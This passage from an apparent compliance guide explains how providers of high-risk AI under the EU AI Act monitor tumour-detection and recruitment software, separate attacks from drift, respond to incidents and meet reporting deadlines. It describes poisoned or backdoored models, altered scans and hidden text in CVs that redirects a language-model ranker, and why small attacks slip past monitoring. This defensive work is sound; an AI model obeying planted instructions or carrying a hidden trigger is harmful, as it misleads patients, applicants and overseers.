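The provider can reduce the risk by reporting test results without explaining how to repeat the attacks. The instructions for use need to state the results and the limits set on the attacker in the tests. The altered scans that worked, the exact filter rules and the wording of successful planted instructions can stay in the technical documentation, which authorities must treat as confidential under Article 78. The "not tested" row can name broad categories of attack and give a precaution for each, such as checking the patient's identity to catch a swapped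 scan. Leaving the row out would hide the gaps from the hospital, but a determined attacker could still find them by trying.

### Performing consistently after release

Article 15(1) requires consistent performance, so the provider has to keep comparing the system in use with the system it tested, and it needs records to do so.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short if a model has been poisoned, because poisoning can go undetected for longer. For each scan, a useful log would contain a hash of the file the software received, the versions of the model and settings, the score, the label and the radiologist's finding. The hospital should store a copy of the log where an intruder in its imaging network cannot change it.

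Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider of the tumour software can monitor inputs, such as image noise, scanner types and failed signature checks, and outputs, such as the share of scans marked suspicious and how often radiologists disagree with the software.

Such monitoring detects large attacks better than small ones. In the earlier example, an attack on 200 of 10,000 scans reduced the number marked suspicious from 1,350 to 1,206. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 34, so a fall of 144 would stand out. But if the attacker altered only ten scans with tumours, about seven warnings would disappear, and nobody would notice. A small hospital is less likely to notice even the larger attack. With 1,000 scans, the same proportional fall is about 14 warnings, and chance alone typically moves the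 number by 11.

#### Attack or drift?

Drift is a gradual change in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answers. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start to see younger patients. Both drift and an attack can lower accuracy, but retraining on recent scans may help with drift and make matters worse if an attacker has altered those scans. Three checks help to tell them apart:

1. **Rerun a fixed set of scans with known diagnoses.** If the answers differ from those at release, something in the model, its settings or the surrounding code has changed. Hashes can show which file it was.
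2. **Compare the scans the software received with the copies stored at the scanner.** A difference means that a fault or a person changed the scans on the way.
3. **Look at where the errors fall.** Drift usually affects everyone who uses the new scanner or belongs to the new patient group. Errors that affect a few patients, always in the same direction, are more suspicious.

None of these checks is conclusive. A backdoor that was present at release passes the first check, because the fixed scans lack the trigger. An intruder who controls the scanner can also alter the stored copies, and an attacker can spread changes over months so that they resemble drift. Some language models give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing has changed, so the provider of recruitment software should repeat each fixed case several times and compare the averages.

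Until the cause is clear, the provider should treat the fall as a possible attack and keep the new data out of training.

### Monitoring without the true answers

To calculate accuracy, the provider needs to know which answers were right. A hospital usually finds out quickly about scans marked "suspicious", because doctors examine those patients further. If the software wrongly clears a scan, the hospital may not learn of the tumour until the patient has symptoms. An employer learns how well its new staff work, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. In both cases, the missing information is what would reveal the attack.

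A second reading of a random sample can partly replace them. Suppose radiologists reread 500 of the 8,650 scans that the software cleared without an attack, and find six missed tumours. That suggests about 104 missed tumours in all:

6 ÷ 500 × 8,650 ≈ 104

With 900 tumours found, the estimated sensitivity is 900 ÷ 1,004, or about 90%. During the attack on 200 scans, the same sample would contain about 14 missed tumours, and the estimate would fall to about 75%. The method is rough, because a sample with six missed tumours is consistent with a true sensitivity from about 80% to 96%. The hospital can narrow this range by combining samples from several months, but the warning would then come later.

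Other substitutes have their own blind spots:

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans with known diagnoses, sent through the live system | A changed model, setting or connection | Attacks on chosen patients |
| A second model of a different design | Scans on which the models disagree | Alterations that fool both |
| Later diagnoses from hospital records | Real missed tumours | Recent ones |
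| The model's own confidence | Unfamiliar or damaged scans | Altered scans that the model misreads with high confidence |
| Recruiters' readings of randomly chosen rejected CVs | Suitable applicants whom the software ranked too low | How those applicants would have done in the job |

Even a second reading of an altered scan works only if the tumour is still visible. If the intruder replaced the whole scan with a healthy person's, the radiologist will clear it too, and only the scanner's copy can reveal the swap.

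### Can people catch what the software misses?

Many providers will name human review as their safeguard. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight and warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Recruiters cannot see hidden text, and experiments by Wanjura and colleagues and by Wirth suggest that the model's answer may not reveal the manipulation either. These experiments examined only what models wrote and did not measure how often recruiters reject manipulated recommendations, so a risk assessment cannot take that rate from them.

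One of the European Commission's examples of indirect harm is a physician who makes a wrong diagnosis after software has analysed a medical image incorrectly. The Commission does not assume that a reviewer will catch such an error.

How much a radiologist helps depends heavily on which scans they read and whether they see the software's answer first. In the earlier example without a defence, the software missed 164 of 200 tumours in altered scans. If radiologists read only the scans marked suspicious, all 164 are still missed. If they instead read every scan before seeing the software's answer, and find 90% of the tumours it missed, only about 16 are still missed. If they see "clear" first, and it persuades them to dismiss half of the tumours they would otherwise have reported, about 90 are still missed.

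The share that radiologists dismiss is an assumption here, but a provider and a hospital can measure it. They can mix altered scans with known diagnoses into a reading exercise, show the software's answer to only some of the radiologists, and compare the results. The exercise should contain few altered scans, because people who expect manipulation look harder for it. For recruitment, recruiters could assess the visible CV before they see its rank.

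### Responding when something goes wrong

The first five steps below are in the order they should begin, though some will overlap. The last item, informing others, should start as soon as the provider suspects a problem that affects them, because the legal deadlines can pass long before the repair is ready.

1. **Contain the problem.** The hospital stops using the affected software and isolates the connection through which the scans arrived. The provider pauses updates and training. Before either changes anything, it should save the model, settings, logs and suspicious scans. Article 73(6) forbids a provider investigating a serious incident to alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before it has informed the authorities. The European Commission gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples.
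2. **Fall back to a backup or a person.** An older version of the software is a good backup if the latest update caused the problem. It may be a poor one against altered scans, which often fool similar models. Radiologists can read the scans alone, but the hospital has to decide beforehand which patients come first when they cannot keep up.
3. **Find the affected decisions.** The search should start from the last date on which the provider can show that the system was sound. If the hospital kept the scanner's hashes, it can find the 200 altered scans by comparing files. Without them, it may have to reread all 8,794 scans that the software cleared. An employer can rank the stored CVs again without their hidden text and contact applicants who should have had an interview.
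4. **Repair the cause.** This may mean closing a hole in the network, changing a filter or retraining the model. A poisoned model needs a trusted starting point.
5. **Retest.** The provider attacks the repaired system with methods designed for the repair, measures its performance on ordinary cases again and corrects the declaration.
6. **Inform everyone affected.** Other hospitals with the same version need a warning as soon as the provider suspects a shared weakness. Patients may need another examination. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform the deployers.

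### Who has to report what

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A fall in accuracy counts only if it leads to one of these outcomes.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversight, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority.

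| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Serious incident | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately, which the Commission's draft reads as within 24 hours |
| Provider | Serious incident | The market surveillance authority where it happened | At most 15 days after becoming aware |
| Provider | A death | The same authority | At most 10 days |
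| Provider | A widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same authority | At most 2 days |

Providers can send an incomplete first report to meet a deadline. Under the draft, if a provider does not answer a deployer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, so a deployer such as a hospital should arrange an emergency contact at the provider in advance.

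The example systems will rarely trigger these reports. For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reporting under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights. A tumour missed because of an altered scan therefore comes under medical device law, which has its own incident rules. In recruitment, the European Commission wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. A single applicant gaining an interview through hidden text would not meet that threshold. Tampering with the employer's stored hiring policy so that the software excludes women could cause a reportable incident.

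#### The state of the guidance

As of December 2026, much of the official help is still missing. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, that was updated for the July amendments, still lists the guidance on serious incidents as a draft. That draft, from September 2025, is partly out of date because it treats machinery as subject to Article 73, and the EU has since moved machinery to Section B of Annex I.

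The European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment software. Guidelines on substantial modification are also planned, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

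Some deployers of Annex III systems, such as public employers that use recruitment software, must also assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before they start using them, and update the assessment when relevant circumstances change. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Sources give different dates for when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply. Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 for incident reporting on Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for products in Section A of Annex I. The later dates are the better reading. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so no system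 is legally high-risk until those rules apply. The earlier date has some support because Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the amended article does not postpone.

#### Vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products and any severe security incident. They must send the national cybersecurity response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

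These duties cover recruitment software that employers install, but not medical devices or, generally, purely hosted services. They apply without proof that a person was harmed. If planted instructions have changed rankings at a customer's company, the provider may have to report the weakness within a day, even though no serious incident has occurred under the AI Act. A CV whose hidden text had no effect is only an attempt. It is unclear whether an applicant who plants such text counts as a "malicious actor" in the definition of active exploitation, so a provider with good evidence of a working attack should ask its national response team whether it must report.

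### When a repair needs a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Until the Commission publishes its guidelines, providers have to judge for themselves whether each repair counts as one.

| Repair | Substantial? | Reason |
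|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version that passed the assessment | Probably not | The provider has already assessed it |
| Removing invisible text before ranking | Probably not, if the provider planned for such filters | The purpose stays the same, and tests can show whether honest applicants keep their ranks |
| Retraining the tumour model on altered scans | Possibly | Sensitivity on ordinary scans may fall |
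| Replacing the ready-made model | Probably | The earlier test results no longer apply |
| Extending the software to another kind of cancer | Yes | The intended purpose changes |

The wording gives providers a reason to plan repairs before release. The tumour software's technical documentation could allow retraining on scans from the listed scanners if sensitivity stays at or above 89% on ordinary scans and 70% under the stated attack. The first assessment then already covers any repair within those limits. An open-ended permission to "improve security" would be much harder to defend, because nobody could have assessed its effects.

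The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in terms of its own cybersecurity requirements and the product's purpose. A security update that only reduces risk will usually fall outside that definition, but it may still be substantial under the AI Act if it makes the software miss more tumours. For a medical device, the provider may then have to return to its notified body while the weakness remains open, and the hospital will depend on its fallback for longer. A hospital that retrains the software itself risks becoming its provider, because Article 25(1) of the AI Act gives that role to a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system.
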